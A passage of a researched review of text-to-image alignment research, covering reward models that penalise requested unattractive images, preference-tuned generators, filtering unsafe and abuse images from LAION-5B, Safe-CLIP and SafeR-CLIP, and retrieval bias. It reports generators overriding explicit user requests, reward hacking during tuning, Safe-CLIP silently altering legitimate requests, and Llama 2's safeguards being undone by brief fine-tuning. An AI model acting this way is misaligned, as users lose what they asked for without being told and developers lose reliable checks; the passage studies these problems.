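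This check is small, and it provides little evidence about the darkest pictures because the team removed images that might upset people. Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and judged the results, which could also favour images that match its own interpretation of the effects. As a second check, the team had GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model, judge the same pairs. Its judgments matched Qwen3-VL's on 85% of the pairs without ties.

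### What the reward models chose

The team gave each reward model the rewritten prompt and both images, then checked whether it scored the image Qwen3-VL had chosen higher than the other. They also tested CLIP and BLIP, which have had no preference training. The last column lists the source of each model's preference data, based on descriptions by Ma and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Source of the choices |
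|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.965 | 0.888 | None |
| CLIP | 0.913 | 0.810 | None |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 | Users |
| HPS | 0.835 | 0.650 | Users |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 | Annotators |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 | Annotators |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 | Annotators |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 | Mostly annotators |

Accuracy alone is misleading here because the unattractive image was nearly always the right answer. Judging from the other scores that Guo's team report for CLIP, it was right about 90% of the time or more. A program that always chose the unattractive image would have been more accurate than PickScore.

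AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, corrects for this. It is the chance that a model favours the unattractive image more strongly in a pair where that image is the right answer than in a pair where it isn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does always choosing the same kind of image. PickScore's 0.713 therefore shows some ability to tell when an image fits an unusual request, though less than CLIP's 0.810. The AUROC values are less precise than the accuracies because they depend on the few pairs in which the conventional image was right.

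HPSv3 did worse than guessing on both measures. Its AUROC of 0.385 means that it tended to penalize the unattractive image more when that image was the right answer. This is probably because the images that followed the prompt best were also the ugliest.

Some of the differences may depend on whose choices the reward models were trained on. The two trained on users' choices were more accurate than all four trained mainly on annotators' choices, although ImageReward's AUROC was about as high as PickScore's. A user who asks for a blurred photo has a reason to choose the blurred one, but an annotator judging someone else's prompt may just choose the nicer picture. The six models also differ in size and design, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation, but developers could test it by training the same design separately on each kind of data.

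### What the generators drew

For the generators, Guo's team counted a success when Qwen3-VL judged that the unattractive image fitted the rewritten prompt better than the conventional image did. The last column gives the unattractive images' average HPSv3 score, which the team calculated with the original caption to measure conventional appeal. A low score means that the generator did make unattractive images.

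| Generator | Tuned for | Success rate | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Base version | 56.0% | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 36.3% | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 59.7% | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | Its developers' own taste | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| SDXL | Base version | 71.7% | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetics | 58.0% | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base version | 70.7% | 6.5 |
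| The same, GenEval version | Following prompts | 72.3% | 6.6 |
| The same, PickScore version | PickScore | 68.7% | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 99.0% | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is a version of Flux Dev that ByteDance tuned with DanceGRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators. It succeeded on about 109 of the 300 prompts, compared with 168 for Flux Dev, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Playground's success rate was also clearly lower than SDXL's.

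Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore showed no such effect. Successes fell from about 212 to 206, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). This fits PickScore's better results in the previous table.

However, the success rate counts even a slight advantage over the conventional image as a success, so it can miss cases where the generator only partly followed the request. When the prompt asked for an unattractive picture, the HPSv3 score fell by an average of 5.2 points for the base version's images but only 2.8 for the PickScore version's. The tuned generator usually changed its images in the requested direction, but by less than the base version did.

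In another experiment, the team gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea a prompt asking for unpopular effects and a Nano Banana image that already had them. Both models still made the image more conventional. DanceFlux raised the HPSv3 score by 3.1 points and Flux Krea raised it by 2.2.

### Sad faces and famous paintings

Unhappy emotions cause similar problems. Guo's team generated pictures of happy people with Nano Banana, then used it to make them look angry, fearful or sad while keeping everything else the same. They gave each model a prompt describing the unhappy version and asked it to choose between the two pictures, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

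| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

BLIP's results show that at least anger and sadness were easy to recognise. But every unhappy picture was made by editing a happy one. If editing left small flaws in the faces, both the flaws and the emotion could have lowered the HPSv3 scores. Making the unhappy picture first and editing it to look happy would separate these explanations.

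The generators' own results don't have this problem. The team used BLIP to measure how well generated faces matched the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger, compared with 0.51 for Flux Dev, but scored higher for happiness, at 0.61 compared with 0.50. In one example, it generated a happy face from a prompt for a sad one.

Some reward models also gave real art low scores. HPSv3 scored Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, a painting with deliberately unnatural colours, at 1.73, even though the prompt specified that style. By comparison, ordinary Nano Banana images averaged 12.1. When the team scored about 10,000 artworks, some reward models rated them below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

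Reward models learn mostly from generated images, so a photographed canvas may be unlike their training data. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't change the outcome, because a generator tuned on these scores would still learn to avoid such styles.

They extend the argument to political art. For a prompt about the horrors of war, DanceFlux generated a clean picture with an inappropriately warm mood, which scored 15.0 on HPSv3. Nano Banana's picture kept the horror and scored 11.9. The researchers call this a form of censorship, though they say it probably wasn't intended. They didn't measure it because they consider the strength of social criticism too subjective to score, so the evidence consists of examples.

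### Is preference tuning the cause?

Guo and colleagues blame preference tuning rather than a failure by the models to understand unusual prompts. Their best evidence is that CLIP and BLIP, which learned only to match images and texts, did better than every reward model. The gap between Flux Dev and DanceFlux also supports their explanation.

The evidence is weaker for HPSv3, the reward model with the worst results, because the team didn't test Qwen2-VL without preference training. The base generators also failed on 28% to 44% of the prompts. The researchers point out that Flux Dev may already have had some aesthetic tuning. Web captions could also be responsible for the failures, since they rarely mention blur or bad lighting.

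DanceFlux also seems to have lost some of its general ability to follow prompts. Its unattractive images had a BLIP score of 0.81 for matching their prompts, compared with 0.89 for Flux Dev's. Sun and colleagues ran DanceGRPO on Flux Dev with the same kinds of reward, and the resulting model scored only 0.54 on GenEval's ordinary prompts. Changing how they calculated the advantages while keeping the same rewards raised this to 0.67. So part of DanceFlux's failure may come from the training method rather than from a bias toward attractive images.

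Flux Krea is an even clearer exception. Its developers also tuned it to a preference, but it had the highest success rate in the Flux family. Guo's team suggest this is because the developers started from a version without aesthetic tuning, tuned it lightly, and aimed for their own taste rather than an average one.

Preference tuning can therefore make a model ignore users who want something else, and probably did so with DanceFlux. The severity depends on the reward model and on how strongly the generator optimises for it. The experiments don't rule out that web pretraining also contributed.

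### Pleasing defaults and explicit requests

Most people who type "sofa" want a nice picture of a sofa, not a gloomy one. Tuning can help a generator make images that users prefer. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tuned version of the generator FLUX.2-dev scored 69 Elo points higher than the original on Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between images without knowing which generator made them. By the standard Elo formula, users would prefer the tuned version about 60% of the time.

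A developer could add that requests for ugly pictures are rare and often ambiguous. Someone who asks for a gloomy living room may want a moody but beautiful photograph. If protecting rare requests made every ordinary picture a little worse, most users would lose out.

A default is meant to fill in what the user leaves unsaid, so when someone asks for blur, the model has no reason to assume they want sharpness. Guo and colleagues compare a preference that overrides the user's request to a machine that sorts pineapples by popular flavour and throws away the sour one a customer ordered.

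Nano Banana's results suggest that developers don't have to choose between users with popular tastes and users who want something else. With ordinary captions, its images averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, almost the same as Flux Dev's 12.2. When the prompt asked for unattractive effects, it produced them 99% of the time, and its average score fell to 2.7. Google hasn't made the model public, so outsiders can't tell which part of its training made this possible or what it required.

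### Tuning methods that could protect unusual requests

Ban's team combined a preference reward with a faithfulness reward based on checklists written for each prompt. The preference reward came from a model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena. For the checklists, a language model turned 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained what the prompt asked for. A multimodal model answered these questions during tuning, and the share of "yes" answers was the faithfulness reward.

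A second checklist, the constraint reward, penalises unrequested additions. It applies only when a language model has classified the user's intent as strict. If a user asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, adding flowers is a legitimate creative choice, so the constraint reward doesn't apply. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether the intent was strict.

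The method also includes detectors for known forms of reward hacking. When the team noticed that tuning made images more photorealistic even if the prompt asked for a cartoon, they added a detector that compares each new image with one from the original generator. If the new image has drifted towards photorealism against the user's wishes, the detector vetoes its preference reward. With $z$ as the preference reward, measured relative to the average, and $v$ as 1 for a veto and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

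$$\bar{z} = z - v \times \max(z, 0)$$

A veto removes a positive preference reward but leaves a negative one unchanged. Passing the detector adds no reward, so the generator can't gain by learning to satisfy the detector. The total reward is the sum of this adjusted preference reward, the faithfulness reward and, for strict prompts, the constraint reward.

In the loneliness poster example, suppose the sunny sofa has a preference reward of +1 and a faithfulness reward of −1, while the gloomy one has −1 and +1. Without a veto or a constraint reward, both totals are 0, so the rewards don't favor the image that follows the request. A detector for unrequested cheerfulness would cut the sunny sofa's preference reward to 0 and its total to −1, leaving the gloomy one with the higher total, but someone would first have to notice the problem and write that detector.

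Ban and colleagues' leaderboard results show that these safeguards are compatible with popular appeal, although the gain for a second generator, Ideogram-4, was only about 20 points. The leaderboard averages ordinary users' votes, so it can't show how well the method handles rare requests for unattractive pictures.

Sun's team changed GRPO to address a different problem, which is that small score differences are more likely to be noise. They stopped dividing by each group's standard deviation and raised the score differences to a power greater than 1, so that small differences have less influence. If the power is 2, a difference one tenth as large has a hundredth of the effect. This would help when the reward model gives the sofas nearly equal scores. If it scores the sunny one much higher, however, the method would amplify that difference.

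Guo's team tried to fix this with negative guidance, which needs no retraining. The user names what the generator should avoid, such as sharpness or bright colours. This method sometimes produced more convincing unattractive images than Nano Banana, but it required careful adjustment of both the negative prompts and the settings.

Developers can also tune a generator without asking anyone which picture looks better. In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) paired each image with its real caption and with a version that a language model had altered, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". They then trained the generator with direct preference optimisation to favour the image more under the real caption than under the altered one. Because both captions are paired with the same image, its beauty gives neither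 an advantage.

A suitable training pair for the poster would be a blurred photo with the captions "a blurred sofa" and "a sharp sofa". Xian's team tuned only Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and fairly small generator, using a million high-quality image-caption pairs that may include few blurred photos. A developer who wanted a model to keep following requests for blur would probably have to add blurred photos on purpose.

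## Does removing unsafe training images make a model safe?

A search for "sofa" can return a sofa with a half-naked person on it because web datasets contain many such pictures. Deleting these pictures before training makes a model safer. But even if developers delete every image that a filter flags, an image generator trained on the rest can still produce unsafe images when someone asks for them, and later training on harmless pictures can make it produce more unsafe images.

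### What auditors found in LAION-5B

When Schuhmann and colleagues released LAION-5B in 2022, they warned that harmful images might remain even in the "safe" subset, which excludes everything their detector tagged. Abeba Birhane and colleagues audited LAION's collections and other large datasets and found hate speech, pornography and stereotyped depictions of people (cited in Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, *No Safe Dose*, 2026).

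In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported the most serious discovery, child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied partly on hashes, which are short codes computed from image files. Some match only an identical file, while others also match a resized or slightly altered copy. Thiel compared them with the hashes of known abuse images and found many hundreds of matches. Classifiers and similarity searches suggested further cases, many of which outside organisations confirmed.

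According to LAION (2024), the Stanford report found 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, or 0.000017% of the dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. The Stanford report urged developers to retire image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (PetaPixel, 2024) reports that the company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024.

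LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and its Canadian counterpart, supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images, and Thiel supplied his own list. LAION had already computed hashes for its dataset in 2023, so it found and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone opening a suspected image. It also removed links from a Human Rights Watch list of 399 that might expose children's private information.

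The new dataset has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs and comes in two versions. For the "research" version, LAION also removed 65 million pairs in which its detector gave the image an unsafe score above 0.95 and the text contained suspicious keywords. For the "research-safe" version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most pornography as well, which removed 176 million pairs, about 3% of the original dataset.

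LAION's detector had scored most of the abuse images Thiel found above 0.95. If the team had deleted the highest-scoring images in 2022 instead of tagging them, most of those abuse images would never have been in the dataset. But LAION also recorded 92 samples with lower scores, which supports its conclusion that filters alone aren't reliable enough. Hash lists are also limited, because they contain only images someone has already reported. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but that figure covers only links its partners knew about.

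Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. Until recently, nobody had tested under controlled conditions how much cleaning improves models trained afterward.

### One generator, seven training sets

Comparing existing generators can't isolate the effect of their training data, because they differ in too many other ways and companies rarely publish the data. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Developers may have become less careful, or newer generators may just be better at producing whatever the prompt describes.

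The team therefore trained the same generator, the 1.2-billion-parameter PRX, on seven datasets. Most of the training images were machine-made, because the team used three public collections of pictures from Flux and Midjourney. A safety model called LlavaGuard checked all 7.94 million images and flagged 96,000 (1.2%). LlavaGuard's nine categories cover hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters.

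The team made a clean dataset by removing all the flagged images. They raised the share of flagged images to 5% and 9.6% by adding duplicates of them, and made smaller datasets by random sampling. They then gave each trained model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, which were likely to elicit unsafe pictures. The last column shows the share of all 10,000 outputs that LlavaGuard judged unsafe.

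| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, counting duplicates | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Among the four large datasets, more unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but the increase levelled off. Three other safety classifiers gave higher or lower figures overall but showed the same pattern.

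Friedrich's team summarised the results with a saturating curve, where $p$ is the unsafe share of the training data in percent and $q$ is the predicted percentage of unsafe outputs:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 \times \frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

The fraction is 0 for a clean dataset and approaches 1 for a heavily contaminated one, so the prediction never exceeds about 27%. On this curve, halving the share of unsafe images from 9.6% to 4.8% would reduce unsafe outputs by only 0.9 percentage points, while halving it from 1.2% to 0.6% would reduce them by 2 points. A filter that catches half of the unsafe images in a heavily contaminated dataset would therefore reduce unsafe outputs only slightly. The curve is only a rough guide, though. It predicts 19.9% unsafe outputs at a 0.6% share, but a model the team later trained at that share produced 18.4%.

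### Does the share or the number of unsafe images matter?

A dataset with a larger share of unsafe images usually has more of them too. The team separated these two factors with two comparisons.

One experiment kept the share of unsafe training images at 1.2% and changed the size of the dataset. The model trained on 8 million images, 96,000 of them unsafe, produced unsafe outputs 20.6% of the time. With 1 million images, 12,100 of them unsafe, the figure was 21.5%, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Cutting the number of unsafe images by a factor of eight therefore made the model no safer. The model trained on 100,000 images did worse, at 23.5%, probably because such a small dataset makes a generator worse in general.

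In the other comparison, the team placed the same 96,000 unsafe images among either 8 million images or 1 million. Unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% with the larger dataset to 26.2% with the smaller one, where the unsafe share was eight times as high.

But the harm could have come from repetition rather than the higher share of unsafe images. Each training run used 25.6 million examples, counting repeats, so each unsafe image appeared about three times in training on 8 million images and about 26 times in training on 1 million.

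To test this, the team trained the model with the 0.6% share for twice as long. This doubled its exposure to unsafe images, to about 310,000 examples, but unsafe outputs barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. The model with the 1.2% share, which had the same exposure in a run of normal length, produced 20.0% unsafe outputs on the same prompts. The gap of 1.2 points could be chance, because these figures come from 4,000 prompts and a single run at 0.6%. The small change after doubling the exposure is better evidence that the share of unsafe images matters rather than the number.

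Friedrich and colleagues conclude that removing a given share of unsafe images works as well for 8 million images as for 1 million, but LAION-5B is nearly 700 times the size of the largest dataset they tested. Their result also can't be extended to child sexual abuse material, because the share Thiel found in LAION-5B is about 35,000 times smaller than 0.6% and the researchers could not legally train or test a model on such images. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) warns that even a small number of these images may be enough for a model to create many realistic new ones.

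### Why "17-fold amplification" is misleading

Friedrich and colleagues report that a model trained on 1.2% unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe outputs, which they call a 17-fold amplification. The division is correct, but a model trained without unsafe images produced 16.6% on the same prompts, so the unsafe images added only about 4 percentage points. The same method would give the clean model an infinite amplification, because it would divide 16.6% by zero.

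The high percentages come mainly from the prompts, since nine out of ten were chosen to elicit unsafe pictures. Separating the two kinds of prompt gives a clearer result:

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

With safe prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe however clean the training data was. The test found no sign that unsafe training images make someone who asks one of these generators for a sofa more likely to get an offensive picture. But it used only 1,000 safe prompts, so it could have missed a difference of half a percentage point, which would affect many people across billions of pictures.

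The table also shows that filtering the original dataset lowered the risk from adversarial prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of about 20%. Friedrich's team report a reduction of about 35%, but they start from the 28.2% risk of a model trained on a dataset to which they had added duplicates of unsafe images.

Filtering barely changed measured image quality. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photos (lower is better), was 28.1 for the clean model and 27.9 for the model trained on the original dataset. Scores for matching the prompt and for predicted human preference also hardly changed. But the team calculated these scores from pictures of everyday scenes, so they don't measure whether the clean model got worse at war photographs or medical illustrations.

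### Why the clean model still produces unsafe images

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe training images, which could explain the 16.6%. The team tested this by keeping only images that LlavaGuard and three other safety models all judged safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the training data, but 13.6% of the new model's outputs were still unsafe.

The team also tested whether the problem comes from training on machine-made images. They trained a model on 1.5 million real images from the web, after removing those that LlavaGuard flagged. It did worse, with 23.1% unsafe outputs. The smaller dataset probably doesn't explain this, because a model trained on 769,000 of the machine-made images produced only 15.3% unsafe outputs.

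Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the generator combines harmless concepts it has learned into harmful pictures. For example, a model that has seen kitchen knives, angry faces and red paint in separate pictures may be able to combine them into a violent scene. They reached this explanation by ruling out others and didn't test it directly. This explanation would account for why the outcome often depends on chance. When the team ran 256 prompts 16 times each through the clean model, 57% of the prompts never led to an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did.

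These figures are imprecise because results vary between runs. The team trained the clean model and the one with a 1.2% unsafe share five times each, and made five sets of pictures with every trained version. The clean model's results ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, and the other model's from 20.6% to 22.9%. The true ranges may differ, because the first row and first column of the published results grid are identical, which looks like a copying error. The averages, 17.7% and 21.8%, still show that filtering helps, but the strictest filter's improvement from 16.6% to 13.6% is small enough that some of it could be due to chance.

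### Later training on safe images

After the main training, developers usually train a generator further, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich's team did this with Alchemist, a collection of about 3,000 high-quality images that all four safety models had judged entirely safe. Unsafe outputs increased for every generator. The clean model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, while the rate for the model with the 9.6% share rose from 26.4% to 32.2%. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the two models shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

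The researchers suspect that the additional training made the models better at producing realistic pictures of all subjects, including unsafe ones. Training on so few images for so long could also have damaged the models. When the team repeated this step on different hardware, one version began to produce visual defects that LlavaGuard mistook for unsafe content. But when they cut the extra training from 20,000 steps to 1,000, the share of the clean model's images flagged as unsafe still rose by 8.7 points, so such damage is unlikely to be the main cause.

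This matters for preference tuning, which also aims to make pictures more attractive. The team didn't test tuning with reward models, but their result suggests that developers should recheck a generator's safety after any step with that aim.

### How Safe-CLIP redirects unsafe requests

Filtering the training data also does little to stop a search model from finding unsafe images. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) tested a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a dataset whose organisers had removed the images that their detectors flagged. The test mixed up to 1,000 real unsafe images with 10,000 random ones and searched the mixture with unsafe queries. The unsafe images came from three sources, and the table shows how often the top result was unsafe.

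| Model | Nudity detector's training images | Explicit websites | Images of harm and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| DataComp model | 55.6% | 49.7% | 64.0% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.4% | 9.8% | 16.7% |

The DataComp model returned unsafe images about as often as the original CLIP. This isn't surprising, because the queries were for unsafe content and a good search model returns what people search for. A search company could avoid the problem by removing unsafe images from the collection it searches, whatever model it uses. But no detector finds them all, and companies also use CLIP inside generators, which have no collection to clean.

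Poppi's team instead changed CLIP so that it ignores the unsafe part of a request. This required groups of four items: a safe caption, its image, an unsafe version of the caption and a matching unsafe image. The team took the safe pairs from MS-COCO and trained the language model Llama 2 to rewrite the captions, starting with 100 examples, which were enough to override its built-in safeguards. They then used direct preference optimisation to favour rewrites that were clearly unsafe but close to the original caption. An image generator made the unsafe pictures. The resulting dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 groups. The team shares the captions only with verified researchers and withholds the unsafe images.

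The training goal has two parts. Let $T$ and $V$ be the text and image encoders being trained, and $T_0$ and $V_0$ frozen copies of the originals. A safe caption and image are $t$ and $v$, and their unsafe versions are $t^*$ and $v^*$. One loss moves unsafe inputs towards their safe counterparts:

$$L_{\text{redirect}} = -\cos(T(t^*), T_0(t)) - \cos(V(v^*), V_0(v))$$

Another keeps safe inputs where they were:

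$$L_{\text{preserve}} = -\cos(T(t), T_0(t)) - \cos(V(v), V_0(v))$$

Two contrastive losses serve the same purposes between texts and images. For example, one makes an unsafe caption more similar to its paired safe image and less similar to the other safe images in the batch.

Suppose a toy model uses two numbers per embedding, with "a sofa" at (1, 0) and "a sofa with a gun on it" at (0.6, 0.8), and the matching photos have the same embeddings. Before training, the query about the gun scores 1.00 with the gun photo and 0.60 with the plain one. If training moves the query's embedding to (0.95, 0.31), it scores 0.82 with the gun photo and 0.95 with the plain one, so the user now gets the plain photo.

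Replacing the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Safe-CLIP also made the generator safer. On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, unsafe outputs fell from 35.7% to 22.2%. On ViSU's test prompts, they fell from 26.2% to 3.6%. The larger drop on ViSU suggests that Safe-CLIP works best on prompts that resemble its training captions.

### SafeR-CLIP and the loss of general accuracy

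Redirecting unsafe inputs can make a model worse at other tasks. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) retrained Safe-CLIP and found that its average zero-shot accuracy on 11 classification datasets fell from 74.3% to 52.2%.

They blame two features of its training. Many of ViSU's safe and unsafe captions have little in common. In one pair, the unsafe caption describes a man stealing from a cash register in a grocery store, while the safe one describes a snowboarder in mid-air. Training on this pair teaches the model that theft should resemble snowboarding. The contrastive loss also pushes each unsafe caption away from every other safe image in the batch, even if one of them would be a sensible replacement.

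SafeR-CLIP pairs each unsafe caption with the most similar safe caption in the whole dataset, according to the original CLIP. It also replaces the contrastive loss for redirection with a comparison between two captions. For an unsafe image, with $\hat{t}$ as the most similar safe caption, the loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\cos(V(v^*),\,T_0(t^*)) - \cos(V(v^*),\,T_0(\hat{t}))}\right)$$

This loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with the safe caption as the winner. If the image's similarity is 0.30 to the unsafe caption and 0.20 to the safe one, the loss is 0.74. If training changes these similarities to 0.15 and 0.28, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss involves no other captions, so it doesn't push sensible alternatives away. Training started with the closest pairs and added harder ones later.

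To test the method, they built NSFWCaps, a benchmark of 1,000 groups whose safe and unsafe captions match more closely. The first two columns show how often an unsafe text query retrieved its safe image first from a collection containing both versions. The control in the second row had extra training on ViSU's safe pairs only.

| Model | ViSU | NSFWCaps | Unsafe outputs on I2P | Zero-shot accuracy |
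|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.8% | 3.8% | 37.1% | 74.3% |
| CLIP, trained further on safe pairs | 2.0% | 4.6% | 34.4% | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 14.5% | 35.4% | 16.1% | 52.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 27.9% | 79.5% | 16.0% | 60.2% |

SafeR-CLIP was much better at finding the safe version of an image and about equally good at preventing unsafe outputs. Some of the table's figures for Safe-CLIP differ from those that Poppi and colleagues published, so only comparisons within the table are reliable. For example, the table gives 14.5% on ViSU and 16.1% on I2P, while Poppi and colleagues reported 8.0% and 22.2%.

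SafeR-CLIP recovered 8 of the 22 points of accuracy that Safe-CLIP had lost. In the control, further training on safe pairs alone lowered accuracy by 7 points, probably because the model adapted to the everyday scenes in MS-COCO and lost some of what it had learned about flower species and car models. Redirection lowered accuracy by another 15 points in Safe-CLIP and 7 in SafeR-CLIP, about half as much. A broader training set might recover much of the remaining loss.

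A large SigLIP model's average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP.

For image generators, simpler methods were even safer. Yousaf and colleagues found that negative prompts, which tell the generator what to avoid, cut unsafe outputs on I2P to 12.3% without changing the text encoder. A related method, Safe Latent Diffusion, reached 12.1% at its strongest tested setting. But these defences only act while the model is running, so they are easier to undo than changes made during training. Friedrich and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open model can remove them.

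### Safe-CLIP in a generator trained from scratch

Friedrich's team also tested whether a safer text encoder helps if the generator uses it from the start of training. PRX normally uses the T5-Gemma encoder. The table shows the share of unsafe outputs with three encoders, after training on 8 million images with or without the flagged 1.2%.

| Text encoder | Flagged images removed | Flagged images kept |
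|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Safe-CLIP and filtering worked well together, but Safe-CLIP contributed more. Even with the flagged images left in its training data, the Safe-CLIP generator produced fewer unsafe pictures than the T5-Gemma generator did after filtering. This is probably because Safe-CLIP gives "a sofa with a gun on it" nearly the same embedding as "a sofa", so the generator receives little information about the gun.

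The researchers say that Safe-CLIP lowers the rate by 42% compared with T5-Gemma. Some of this reduction comes from switching to any CLIP encoder. The rate was 14.7% with ordinary CLIP and 9.6% with Safe-CLIP, a 35% reduction. Both CLIP encoders scored lower than T5-Gemma on predicted human preference, although Safe-CLIP did no worse than CLIP.

The generator became less safe with later training even when it used the safer encoder, Safe-CLIP. After the shorter round of training on Alchemist, its share of unsafe outputs rose from 9.2% to 18.6%, though this was still below T5-Gemma's 24.5%.

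### Who decides what is unsafe?

All of these percentages depend on how "unsafe" is defined. When Friedrich's team ran four safety models on the same 7.94 million training images, LlavaGuard flagged 1.2%, ShieldGemma 1.7%, Stable Diffusion's own checker 2.4% and LlamaGuard 12.8%. A developer who switched from LlavaGuard to LlamaGuard would delete about ten times as many images. The rates were closer on real photos, ranging from 0.9% to 3.4%.

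The categories are also broad. LlavaGuard's include disasters and emergencies, so a news photo of a flood could count as unsafe. Safe-CLIP's twenty include suffering, blood, weapons and theft. An image can fit any of these categories without being illegal, and Friedrich and colleagues stress that their results don't show whether a model breaks any law.

Many people have good reasons to ask for such pictures. A nurse may need an image of a bleeding wound for a training course, and a history teacher may want a photo of soldiers with rifles. Safe-CLIP is designed to give the teacher a similar picture without the weapons. The retrieval tests for both Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP count this substitution as a success. Neither team's main experiments measure how often the models alter legitimate requests.

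The change is also hard to notice. If a search engine refuses a query, the teacher knows to look elsewhere, but if it returns pictures of people standing in a street, she or he may conclude that the collection has no photos of soldiers. The generator that turned a prompt about the horrors of war into a clean, warm picture failed in a similar way, although its developers had tuned it for human preference, not safety.

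Some of these mistakes may be worth accepting. A company that runs a search engine for schoolchildren might rather lose a few history photos than show one pornographic image. But an encoder like Safe-CLIP applies one definition of unsafe content to every user. A search-time filter can have different settings for a school and a hospital, and can notify users when it hides results.

Developers can also choose which categories to filter. In Friedrich's original dataset, weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged images, but keeping the flagged images raised weapon outputs by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9% of the flagged images, and nude outputs rose by 1.8 points. Hate and self-harm outputs showed no consistent response to the amount of unsafe training data. Removing every picture of a weapon would therefore make the generator much less useful to the history teacher and only slightly safer,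 while removing explicit images would improve safety more.

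## Do larger models or cleaner datasets reduce bias?

A dataset can pass every safety filter and still contain very few pictures of male nurses, or of pickup trucks on city streets. Models trained on it learn these imbalances.

Social bias is the tendency to return mostly one group of people for a neutral query, such as mostly women for "nurse". Each picture may match what the user typed, but someone designing a recruitment brochure probably wanted a mix of people and didn't think to ask for it.

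A misleading cue is a feature that often appears with an object but doesn't define it. If most pickup trucks in the training photos are on country roads, a model may partly recognise them by the road. A search for "pickup truck in a city street" could then rank a picture without a pickup first, failing to give users even what they explicitly asked for.

### Searching for a nurse

Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, measured social bias in searches for 33 healthcare jobs. They used two OpenAI CLIP models and two open models trained on LAION data to search FairFace, a demographically balanced collection of 108,501 face photos. For queries such as "Photo of a nurse", they counted the men among the top 100 results.

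| Job | Men in the top 100, average | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4% | 1–10% |
| Hospital receptionist | 10% | 0–28% |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 13–81% |
| Paramedic | 76% | 73–79% |
| Ambulance driver | 91% | 88–95% |

A face shows little about a person's job, so these rankings depend almost entirely on associations from the training data. In a collection of workplace photos, uniforms and equipment would also affect the scores. Most nurses in many countries are women, so an equal split isn't the only reasonable target. Anyone measuring bias has to choose a baseline.

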